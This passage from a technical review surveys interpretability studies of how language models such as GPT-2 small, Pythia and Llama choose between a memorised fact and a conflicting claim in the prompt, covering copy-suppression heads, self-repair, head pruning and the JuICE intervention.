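Pushing the model toward memorised answers worked much less well. Amplifying the memory head raised their share only from 43% to about 50%, and turning down the in-context head also had a small effect. Amplifying the in-context head raised in-context answers by 12 points but lowered memorised ones by about 20, so some replies gave neither city.

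Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge, so adjusting attention alone may not be enough. An attention head can carry a stored fact to the end of the prompt, but amplifying the head cannot strengthen a fact that the earlier layers only weakly retrieved. Copying doesn't have this problem because the false city is already in the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also examined the weights of the memory head, 15.7. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix that determines what the head writes into its main directions, then projected each direction onto the vocabulary. Many of the directions were geographical. One produced "Italian", "Italy", "pasta" and "Naples", and another "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The researchers concluded that the head supplies geographical information and does not represent truth in general. Amplifying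 it may therefore raise the scores of many places besides the right capital.

They found no such pattern in the in-context head, but the paper is inconsistent about which head that is. It is 19.14 in the main text, 19.12 in a table and 19.4 in the weight analysis. Another head, 11.11, had much the same effect on the answers as 15.7, but its weights showed no clear geographical theme. So even when intervening on a head changes the answer, the head's role may be hard to interpret.

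The memory head also failed outside geography. Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and scaling factors to CounterFact, a set of statements on many topics that Meng and colleagues assembled for their editing experiments. Each statement comes with its true ending and a plausible false one. Memorised and in-context answers both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common.

### Following both answers through the layers

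Ortu and colleagues took their 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, so they covered more topics from the start. They kept statements whose true and false endings were each a single token, and put these statements into the "Redefine" pattern of the iPhone prompt. They call the two endings the factual and the counterfactual token. They studied GPT-2 small in most detail and repeated the analysis on Pythia-6.9B.

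The dataset was meant to include only statements that the model completed correctly without the false sentence, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the factual token was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. In the rest, the false statement was competing with a fact that the model would not have produced anyway. The problem is much smaller for Pythia-6.9B, which passed the check on 9,137 prompts.

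The main measure is a margin. For the output of any attention block or MLP layer at the last position, Ortu and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{cofa}}) - \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{fact}})$$

where $t_{\text{cofa}}$ is the counterfactual token ("Google"), $t_{\text{fact}}$ the factual token ("Apple"), and BlockLogit the amount that the block adds to a token's logit. A positive margin means that the block pushes towards the false answer, and a negative one that it pushes towards the fact. Added up over all the blocks and the starting vector, the margins give the final log-odds of "Google" over "Apple", up to normalisation and constant offsets.

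GPT-2 small gave the counterfactual token a higher final probability than the factual one in 96% of the prompts. One sentence in the paper lists the factual token as dominant in 96% of cases, but this must be a slip, because the rest of the paper puts the factual token ahead in about 4% of cases before any intervention.

The logit lens shows that both tokens' logits at the last position start below 1 and rise to around 15 by the final layer. The two stay close together through the first five layers. The counterfactual token then moves ahead and its lead grows gradually, so the answer doesn't flip at any single layer.

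In the first layers, the lens shows the factual token most strongly at the subject ("iPhone") and the counterfactual token most strongly at the false word. The first MLP layer roughly doubles the factual token's logit at the subject, from 0.9 to 1.93 in the prompt's second sentence. This looks like the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described, but Dotsinski and colleagues point to a simpler explanation, which is that many of the prompts ask who makes a product such as "Microsoft Office 2007", where the subject already contains the answer.

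Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the logit lens to 31 models on the capitals task. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The lens is least reliable in early layers, so the answers may separate earlier than it shows.

### Attention blocks, and then single heads

Attention blocks produced larger margins than MLP layers almost everywhere in GPT-2 small. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the measurement, the attention margins peaked at about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9, while the largest MLP margin was around 0.7. A margin of 1.3 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 3.7, and one of 0.7 doubles them. The larger attention margins fit the copying circuit, in which only attention can move the false word to the end of the prompt. Averaged over prompts, the last attention block had a margin of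 about −0.8, which favours the fact.

A few heads account for most of this. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, so GPT-2 small's last layer is layer 11. L7H2 and L7H10 together supply 75% of layer 7's push towards the false answer, and L9H6 and L9H9 supply 65% of layer 9's. L10H0 and L10H10 also push strongly towards the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 supply about 70% of the network's total push towards the fact. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* confirms that in GPT-2 the contest takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a small set of heads.

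L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, but they lower its score. This is surprising because heads that recall the fact would be expected to attend to "iPhone" and raise the score of "Apple". Their average contributions to the counterfactual token's logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the network, and they gave the factual token no unusual boost. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the false answer may be easier for a head to learn than raising the true one.

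The two heads can make "Apple" win just by lowering the score of "Google". The other tokens keep their order, so if "Apple" was second, it moves into first. Other components had already supplied the fact by raising "Apple" above the rest of the vocabulary. Later work has challenged the original account of whether the heads respond to false statements in particular or block copying of any kind.

Two interventions support this description. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. They then multiplied the weight with which the heads attend from the last position to the false word. Of the factors they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best, raising factual answers from 4% to about 50%. This changed two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 small computes for such a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, increasing the weight fivefold in three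 heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

A head's attention weights at one position add up to 1, so multiplying a weight by five can push it above 1, which the head could not do on its own. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and found that the share of factual answers rises and then falls as the factor increases, because the model begins to produce words that are neither of the two answers. In their runs on GPT-2, a factor of 10 did slightly better than 5.

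### When the two answers resemble each other

The choice of false answer also affects which answer the model gives. Ortu and colleagues measured how similar the factual and counterfactual tokens are using Word2Vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words it appears near. They sorted the 10,000 prompts into ten groups by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In every model they tested, factual answers became more common as similarity increased. Pythia-6.9B gave the factual token in almost 45% of the prompts where the two tokens were most similar, compared with 30% overall.

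Ortu and colleagues describe this as confusion, in which similar words lead a model to give the factual answer by mistake. They treat that answer as an error because the prompt asks the model to redefine something. In their view, larger models are more prone to this confusion because they have more knowledge to draw on.

The margin formula suggests another possible explanation, which they did not test. If similar words have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, any component's margin between them is small, and a copying head that raises "Google" raises "Apple" nearly as much. The copying heads would then lose most of their advantage. But Word2Vec is a separate model, so words it places close together may not have similar rows in GPT-2 or Pythia.

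### What the researchers concluded, and how far it reaches

Ortu and colleagues concluded that a factual answer comes mainly from suppressing the false token, and less from promoting the true one. They noted that Yu and colleagues had found more heads that favour the fact, some in earlier layers, and had struggled to raise the share of memorised answers. They attributed the difference to their own broader range of topics, the framing of the prompts, or their own narrower intervention, which changed a single attention weight per head instead of the whole head.

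The models also started from different points. Amplifying heads brought all three to about 50%, but Pythia-1.4b began at 43% on the capitals task, while GPT-2 small began at 4% on prompts that repeat the false sentence word for word. GPT-2 small's much larger gain therefore reflects how strongly its prompts favoured copying as much as how well the intervention worked.

Yu and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept for controlling, at run time, whether a model uses its memory or the prompt. They used only one template and one kind of fact, so they said they could not make general claims about what individual heads do. They added that other components probably play the same role in other tasks. Later work reports heads that switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other when the conflict changes slightly.

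Ortu and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on GPT-2 small, that the logit lens is weak in early layers, and that their prompts were simple. They left open whether the suppression they found would also explain factual answers in larger models. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for the same specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B and found much weaker specialisation. Amplifying the two heads that most favoured the fact increased factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

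## Do the heads that favour the fact recall it, or only block copying?

Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the true answer mainly when two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the false one. If the prompt's first sentence says that Google developed the iPhone, the heads might lower "Google" because it contradicts what the model learned about the iPhone. They might also lower it only because the model is about to repeat a word from the prompt, in which case they would lower "Apple" too if the first sentence were true. We can't tell which explanation is right from the original dataset, because the repeated word in its prompts is always false.

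### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text, without planting any false statements. They illustrate what the head does with the phrase "All's fair in love and war". When GPT-2 small reaches the word "and", the computation has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the score of "love", a word that has already appeared in the text.
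2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because its query matches the word that the residual stream currently favours.
3. The head adds a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love", which makes it easier for "war" to win.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and they use the term "negative head" for a head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. A head that does copy suppression acts on a word only if the word appears earlier in the text and earlier layers already predict it.

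In the iPhone prompt, copying heads in layers 7 and 9 raise the score of "Google", so it meets both conditions by layer 10. This would explain why L10H7 attends to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and why it lowers the score of "Google" without unusually boosting "Apple".

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which the researchers examined without running the model on any text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

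They then calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted word itself. The match was much weaker when they used the current input word instead of a predicted one, so the head does more than look for repeated words. These calculations involve only a predicted word and the words in the text, without the subject and relation the head would need to compare "Google" with a stored fact.

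### How much of the head this explains

To find out how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those same tokens. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions with the reduced head, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average change with the head's direct effect ablated, then

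$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Both changes were calculated as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reduced head changed the predictions only 23.1% as much as removing the head did, which gives a result of 76.9%.

An appendix to the 2024 version of *Copy Suppression* repeats the calculation with the absolute change in the model's loss on each prediction, which lowers the share explained from 76.9% to 45%. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% on the original measure, though none scores as high as L10H7. The test is therefore fairly generous, and part of the 76.9% may come from its design. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot explain precisely when copy suppression switches on, or how strongly.

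Half of the head's benefit to the model came from 5% of its predictions. McDougall and colleagues sampled these predictions and found that 80% of the sample fitted the three-step description. In one, the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowered the score of a third "Adobe", which helped the correct next word, "passwords".

### Why a model would learn to block its own copying

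A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct. Training strongly discourages overconfidence, because the loss rises steeply when the model gave the actual next token a very low probability. Suppose a model raises its probability for a copied word from 99% to 99.9%, which cuts the probability left for all other words from 1% to 0.1%. The loss falls by about 0.009 if the copied word is correct, but rises by about 2.3 if it is wrong.

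Copying is a likely source of overconfidence. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so many components raise its score. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head in GPT-2 small affects calibration. Most heads made the model more overconfident, while L10H7 made it less so. Removing L10H7's direct contribution to the output changed the model from overconfident overall to underconfident.

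McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect, not the reason the head formed. They suggest it may have formed to cancel naive copying in earlier layers. A third possibility is that it counters GPT-2's tendency to predict the current word again, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. But the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

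On any of these theories, the head can help the model give true answers without storing any facts. Web text seldom repeats words as often as the copying heads predict, and a head that corrects for this will sometimes make a false word less likely, but it will also do this to correct words. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 worsened the model's predictions almost as often as it improved them, although its average effect was beneficial.

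More evidence comes from sequences of random tokens, which contain no facts. While studying induction heads, Olsson and colleagues also found heads with the opposite effect, which find the earlier occurrence of a repeated passage and lower the score of the token that came next. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and suspected that their behaviour was also copy suppression. They scored heads in several model families on random sequences and on a task about names, and heads that suppressed copying on one task tended to suppress it on the other. L10H7 ranked first on both, and its suppression on random tokens cannot depend on whether a statement is true.

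### Self-repair

In the task about names, two people, such as John and Mary, go to a store, and Mary then hands over a bottle of milk. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and GPT-2 small completes it with "John". Three heads in layer 9, called name mover heads, copy "John" to the output. L10H7 and L11H10 then lower the score of "John", but not enough to change the answer.

When researchers remove the name mover heads, the model's preference for "John" over "Mary" falls by less than those heads had contributed. Later components compensate for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Copy suppression causes some of this self-repair. Once nothing copies "John", L10H7 and L11H10 have little to suppress, and the score of "John" recovers by the amount they had been taking away. Other heads, called backup heads, attend more to "John" when the name movers are gone and raise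 its score.

To divide the credit, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component $c$ contributed to the log-odds of "John" over "Mary" before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The component's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%, and McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of that to copy suppression. The figure comes from one sentence pattern in one small model.

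Suppose the name movers add 6 to the log-odds of "John" and the negative heads subtract 2. Ablating the name movers removes their 6, but the negative heads also stop subtracting their 2, so the log-odds drop by only 4. A researcher who takes this drop as the name movers' contribution will underestimate it by a third.

The same applies to the iPhone prompt. Removing the heads that copy "Google" also weakens the suppression of "Google", so the copying heads look less important than they are. Removing L10H7 alone is also misleading, because "Google" then reaches layer 11 with a higher score and L11H10 suppresses it more. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing L10H7 and L11H10 together, but other components may still have adjusted.

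Self-repair also shows that the description of copy suppression is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers influence the negative heads through more than the part of their output that directly raises the score of "John". If the negative heads responded only to the predicted word, that part should explain all of the influence. L10H7 may therefore respond to something besides the word the model is about to repeat, but nobody has identified what.

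### What happens when the prompt is true

Campregher and colleagues tested a case missing from the original dataset. They replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so the iPhone prompt became "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". They then multiplied the heads' attention to that word, as Ortu and colleagues had done with the false word. This should do little harm if the heads suppress only false words, but should make correct answers rarer if they suppress copying in general.

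Correct answers became steadily rarer as the factor increased. GPT-2 gave the true word less than 90% of the time at a factor of 5 and less than 70% at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also". The intervention makes GPT-2 more accurate after a false statement but less accurate after a true one.

Multiplying an attention weight by ten might damage the model, so Campregher and colleagues also boosted randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2. With factors up to 10, the model still gave the false word most of the time. This shows that the original result depends on the particular heads. The control used the prompts with false statements, however, and the result for true statements still fits the weights of L10H7, which lower the score of nearly any word the head attends to.

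*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, by Wiegman and colleagues, describes the heads in GPT-2 as regulating copying, by suppressing it when the information is counterfactual and promoting it when the information is factual. Campregher and colleagues' result contradicts the second claim, since boosting the heads made the model less likely to repeat a true word.

The two findings might be compatible if "factual information" includes words in the subject's name. In "Microsoft Office 2007 was developed by", the model can copy the right answer from the product name. Boosting a head's attention to the false word lowers only that word's score, so "Microsoft" gains an advantage without the head raising its score. This explanation is speculative. Alternatively, the strength of suppression might depend on whether the copied word agrees with what the model recalled. McDougall and colleagues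 did not explain what sets that strength, so their account leaves this possibility open.

The reproducibility study also reports that boosting several of these heads together improves factual accuracy by more than the separate gains would suggest, and that suppressing the copying heads improves it further. The larger combined gain could arise even if the heads' effects simply add, because accuracy counts only which answer comes first. If "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 in log-odds and boosting either head reduces the lead by 2, neither boost alone changes the answer, but both together do.

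### Answers contained in the subject's name

Campregher and colleagues found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. When they boosted the two heads by a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with this hint and 23% of those without it.

The overall rate of about 50% that Ortu and colleagues reported averages these two very different groups. Given the group sizes, about five in six of the true answers under boosting came from prompts where the model could have copied the answer from the name. On the prompts without a hint, 45% of answers were neither the true word nor the false one, so suppressing the false word often left the model with no good candidate.

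Hints may be so common because of the filter that Ortu and colleagues meant to apply, since a small model such as GPT-2 is more likely to complete a statement correctly when the name contains the answer. In the Pythia-6.9B dataset, 28.6% of the prompts have a hint. The gap between prompts with and without a hint was also much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where boosting raised true answers on prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model relies more on recall.

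GPT-2's 23% is hard to interpret. Dotsinski and colleagues found that only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts pass that filter, so the low figure reflects both GPT-2's limited knowledge and the heads' inability to supply a missing fact.

The two heads can only let through an answer that another component has already raised. That component may recall facts, as the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues described do, or it may be a head that copies part of a product name. L10H7 does the same thing in both cases, so getting a true answer by boosting is weak evidence that the model recalled anything.

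### How much the wording matters

Dotsinski and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 gives the false answer mostly because the prompt repeats a sentence, and that the instruction "Redefine" matters little. To test this, they rebuilt the datasets with working filters and changed the wording in two ways.

Changing the first word made a small difference. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 5.0% of prompts beginning with "Redefine", 6.4% with "Assess" and 1.9% with "Review". When the prompt asked a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence, the model gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. This is about as often as Ortu and colleagues achieved by boosting two heads.

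The comparison is not exact, because the question dataset is smaller and its prompts differ somewhat. Dotsinski and colleagues also excluded prompts where the unmodified model gave neither of the two answers, which inflates both figures.

They then boosted L10H7 and L11H10 on the questions. The paper reports 94% true answers, but only among prompts where the model still gave one of the two answers. The full counts for the 4,329 prompts are as follows.

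| GPT-2 small on questions | Heads unchanged | Heads boosted fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

Boosting the heads removed nearly 2,000 false answers but added only about 600 true ones, raising true answers from 50% to 64% of all prompts. Most of the removed answers were replaced by some third word, as one would expect if the heads suppress the copied word without promoting the fact.

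Campregher and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the sentence structure. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts in the original form, where the two sentences match. When they changed only the first sentence, to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", the number rose to 2,186, and boosting the heads fivefold raised it to 7,651. When both sentences used the "Consider" form, and so matched again, the model gave the true answer only 45 times before boosting.

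The best boosting factor also fits this pattern. A factor of 10 worked better than 5 when the sentences had the same structure, and 5 worked better when the structures differed. Sentences with the same structure trigger the copying heads more strongly, so the heads that work against copying need a larger boost. When the structures differ, copying weakens even though the fact and the false statement stay the same.

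### Topics and larger models

If L10H7 blocks copying of any kind, boosting it should work about equally well on every topic. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic and found that, after boosting, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. Cars and computers make up more than half of the dataset, and nearly all their prompts ask which company makes a product. Arts and entertainment prompts tend to ask about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, and the names in those prompts rarely contain the answer.

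The difference between topics may therefore come from the hints, although Dotsinski and colleagues could not separate the effect of the hints from that of the topic itself or the difficulty of the questions. They also tried a second dataset, MQuAKE, which covers other subjects, but only 228 prompts passed their filters, and boosting the heads had a weaker effect there.

Campregher and colleagues found that the strength of individual heads varied with the type of answer more in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2. Head L20H18, which on average favours the true answer more than any other head, contributed little when the answer was an organisation. When they examined its weights, they found mostly words for places and languages. This head is more specialised than L10H7 appears to be, but distinguishing places from other words isn't enough to select the right place.

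Neither replication shows whether specialisation grows with model size, because GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B also differ in design and training data. Campregher and colleagues say a proper test would need several sizes from one model family. They also did not boost heads separately for each topic.

Heads that play this role are harder to find in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact had little effect. Dotsinski and colleagues also found one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the false answer, but switching it off had only a mild effect. Support for the true answer was spread over many heads. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

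McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Individual heads had a much smaller effect on the output, which suggests that larger models spread copy suppression across more heads. On the names task, the Llama-2 models had no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. But the logit lens is less reliable on some models, and Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama 3.1 8B lacked specialised heads or their method had missed them.

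The three replications are not fully independent. They share a co-author, Maria Heuss, and both Campregher's and Dotsinski's groups worked from Ortu and colleagues' code and data. Their agreement shows that the original measurements can be repeated, but it is weaker evidence that the same competition between mechanisms would appear in prompts another group designed from scratch. Dotsinski and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or hold conversations. They are wary of extending their conclusions to chat models, whose later training may change how much weight they give to a user's claims.

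## Do attention heads and MLP layers keep fixed sides, and does one switch decide?

In copy suppression, the head L10H7 lowers the score of a copied word whether the word is true or false, so a head can follow a fixed rule without always supporting the same side. Some researchers have nevertheless sorted heads into those that support memory and those that support the prompt. Others have looked for a single internal switch that selects between the two.

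### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, argue that some heads support the answer from memory and others support the answer in the prompt. Their prompts resemble those of Yu and colleagues, for example "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence. They analysed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in detail and tested their method on six more models, up to Llama-2-13B.

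One experiment blocked the last position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. The false sentence therefore supports both answers, because the model can copy "Rome" from it and also uses "France" there to recall "Paris".

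The researchers then added a true sentence, so that the prompt gave both capitals. GPT-2 XL answered with the true one 97.6% of the time. It now copied "Paris" from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the word "France". So a true answer can come from either pathway, depending on what else the prompt contains.

To score individual heads, Jin and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one head while holding the others still:

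1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with a meaningless placeholder instead of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head held at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt.

If $P$ is a probability in the original run and $P_h$ the same probability after patching head $h$, the head's score is the average over prompts of

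$$\big(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big) - \big(P_h(\text{Rome}) - P_h(\text{Paris})\big)$$

A high score means the head moves the model towards "Rome" by reading that word. For memory heads, the placeholder replaces the country's name, and the score measures the push towards "Paris". The other heads stay frozen, so they can't compensate for the missing one, which avoids much of the self-repair problem.

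Jin and colleagues then zeroed the heads that most hindered the answer they wanted, usually about 5% of all heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over the eight models, this raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. When they wanted answers from the prompt instead, the share rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. Yu and colleagues had scaled single heads and produced large changes in only one direction. Written instructions were also unreliable. When the prompt told Llama-2-13B to use its memory and ignore the context, its share of answers from memory fell from 60.6% to 0.4%.

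The researchers concluded that they had found universal memory and context heads, because heads chosen on capitals also worked on other questions, though the effect varied in size. In GPT-2 XL, removing the same heads raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 42.2% to 74.4% for questions about official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for questions about a country's continent. In Llama-2-13B, the share for continent questions rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%.

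On a more realistic test, where the prompt contained five retrieved passages, pruning alone raised the share of correct answers by an average of about 5 percentage points across three models. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions and say they did not measure what else the models lost. Pruning sixty heads together is also weak evidence about each one, since a group can favour memory overall even if some heads in it don't always do so.

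### When a head changes sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. They worked mainly with Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, and used three versions of each question about a capital. The first contained no false claim, the second contained one false sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing", and the third contained a paragraph that presented Beijing as the heart of France and a centre of politics and the arts.

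They zeroed one head at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. The table shows how removing each head changed the probabilities of both answers (9.3 means head 3 in layer 9).

| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | True answer, one sentence | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
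| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Heads 9.3 and 13.5 suppressed the false answer after one false sentence but supported it after a false paragraph. The paper confusingly calls all four heads "context heads". If removing a head helps the false answer, that head was working against the context, so Jin and colleagues would have called it a memory head. Heads 9.3 and 13.5 reversed their effect under either label.

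This is strong evidence that a head's effect can depend on the prompt, but it comes from four heads in one model on one topic. Fouilhé and colleagues read it as showing that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. But the paragraph is a large change, since it is longer, repeats the false city three times and adds a question. We can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

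The measurement also includes all the effects of removing the head, including how later components respond. A head could write the same thing into the residual stream in both cases and still help different answers if later heads used it differently. Li and colleagues similarly describe a component's contribution as depending on the residual stream it receives.

They found the same pattern when they removed whole attention blocks and MLP layers, but much of it could simply be damage from the removals. Removing nearly any component made the true answer less likely on prompts with no false claim and more likely on prompts with a false paragraph. The model had answered all the prompts with no false claim correctly, so the true answer's probability had more room to fall than to rise. After a false paragraph, that probability was only about 0.03, so it could hardly fall further. The table is harder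 to explain this way. Removing 8.0 or 15.6 made the false answer more likely after a paragraph too, so its probability could move in both directions.

Some components did have consistent effects. In 6 of the model's 26 layers, removing the attention block made the true answer more likely in all three versions of the prompt. Removing one of the MLP layers had the same effect.

### Interventions that interfere with each other

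Jin and colleagues removed many heads at once, assuming their effects would combine. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on the paragraph prompts. They ranked heads by how much removing each one alone helped the true answer, then removed the top-ranked heads together. The probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 with no heads removed to 0.12 with the top head removed and 0.24 with the top three removed, but fell back to 0.14 with the top ten removed.

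A likely reason is that removing an early head changes the input to the later ones. A later head that favoured the false answer in the original run may favour the true answer once the early head is gone, in which case removing the later head too makes the result worse.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), deals with this problem in two ways. It first selects heads using four example questions, each in all three versions. It keeps only heads whose scaling never hurts the desired answer in any version, and takes the best five or ten. It then runs the model twice on each new prompt. The first run is normal, and JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's new output.

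Suppose a head's output is $h$ in the first run and $h'$ in the second, where interventions on earlier heads have changed its input. Scaling the head within a single run with factor $\beta$ gives $h' + \beta h'$, whereas JuICE gives

$$h' + \beta h$$

With $\beta = -1$, single-run scaling removes the head's output, because $h' - h' = 0$. JuICE leaves $h' - h$, the head's current output minus its original output. If the head has changed sides, JuICE keeps its new contribution and subtracts the old one.

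Li and colleagues compared the methods on questions about six topics, including capitals, athletes' sports and book authors. They used the capitals questions to choose all the heads. The table shows the average share of true answers after a false paragraph. The single-run version uses the same heads as JuICE, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of running the model twice.

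| Model | Unmodified | Pruning | Scaling in one run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |

Pruning is Jin and colleagues' method, using 200 examples to choose heads. It reached between 88% and 92% on capitals in these three models, but its average is low because it failed on less related topics. In Gemma-2b, for example, it gave no correct book authors. Pruning nearly matched JuICE after a single false sentence in Llama-2-7B, at 82.0% against 82.5%.

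So the heads that Jin and colleagues' method selects can still work, at least as a group, when the context grows from a sentence to a paragraph, but they often don't carry over to new topics. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that their memory head mostly supplied geographical words. JuICE also selected its heads using prompts about capitals, but they transferred much better. Heads that keep the same side across different kinds of prompt may therefore be more general, and the search for heads with stable roles may still succeed.

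### Why training could produce heads with two roles

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical account, using a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. It has to learn two tasks, and every sequence in both tasks ends with the same token, $q$.

In the recall task, a subject token $s$ appears among filler tokens, and the model has to produce the answer that goes with it. In the copying task, $q$ also appears earlier, followed by a token $b$, and the model has to produce $b$. Induction heads follow this same rule.

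The researchers show that one set of weights can solve both tasks perfectly. The first head works like the previous-token head in the copying circuit, so it marks $b$ as having followed $q$. The second head does everything else, and four numbers describe it. $C_1$ is how strongly it matches a token that followed $q$, and $C_2$ is how strongly it matches a subject. $C_3$ is how strongly it copies the token it reads, and $C_4$ is how strongly it writes the stored answer for a subject.

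The conflict appears when a sequence contains both a subject and an earlier $q$ followed by $b$. Attention weights grow exponentially with the strength of the match, so the head's push towards $b$ is proportional to $e^{C_1} C_3$, and its push towards the stored answer is proportional to $e^{C_2} C_4$. The model gives the stored answer if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

For example, let $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$. The push towards copying is about 20 and the push towards recall about 7, so the model copies. If training strengthens the stored answer until $C_4 = 3$, the push towards recall rises to about 22 and the model gives the stored fact. Both answers compete inside a single head here. Li and colleagues note that these strengths depend on the number of training examples for each task, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that models more often recall the capitals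 of frequently mentioned countries.

Pruning can also fail in the small model. Suppose copying usually wins. Both heads then look like context heads in the original run, so a researcher who wants the fact removes both, leaving nothing to supply it. If the researcher removes only the first head, the mark on $b$ disappears, so the second head can no longer find $b$ and instead attends to the subject and recalls the fact. JuICE subtracts the second head's original output, which was mostly $b$, and keeps the fact that the head produces in the second run.

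Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can produce a head with two roles, in an even simpler setting that assumes the first layer is already learned. But the design nearly forces this outcome, because both tasks share the trigger $q$ and the second layer has only one head. Real models have hundreds of heads and could assign the tasks to different ones. They also have MLP layers, which may store much of their factual knowledge, so the proof doesn't show how common two-role heads are in real models.

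### What the MLP layers contribute

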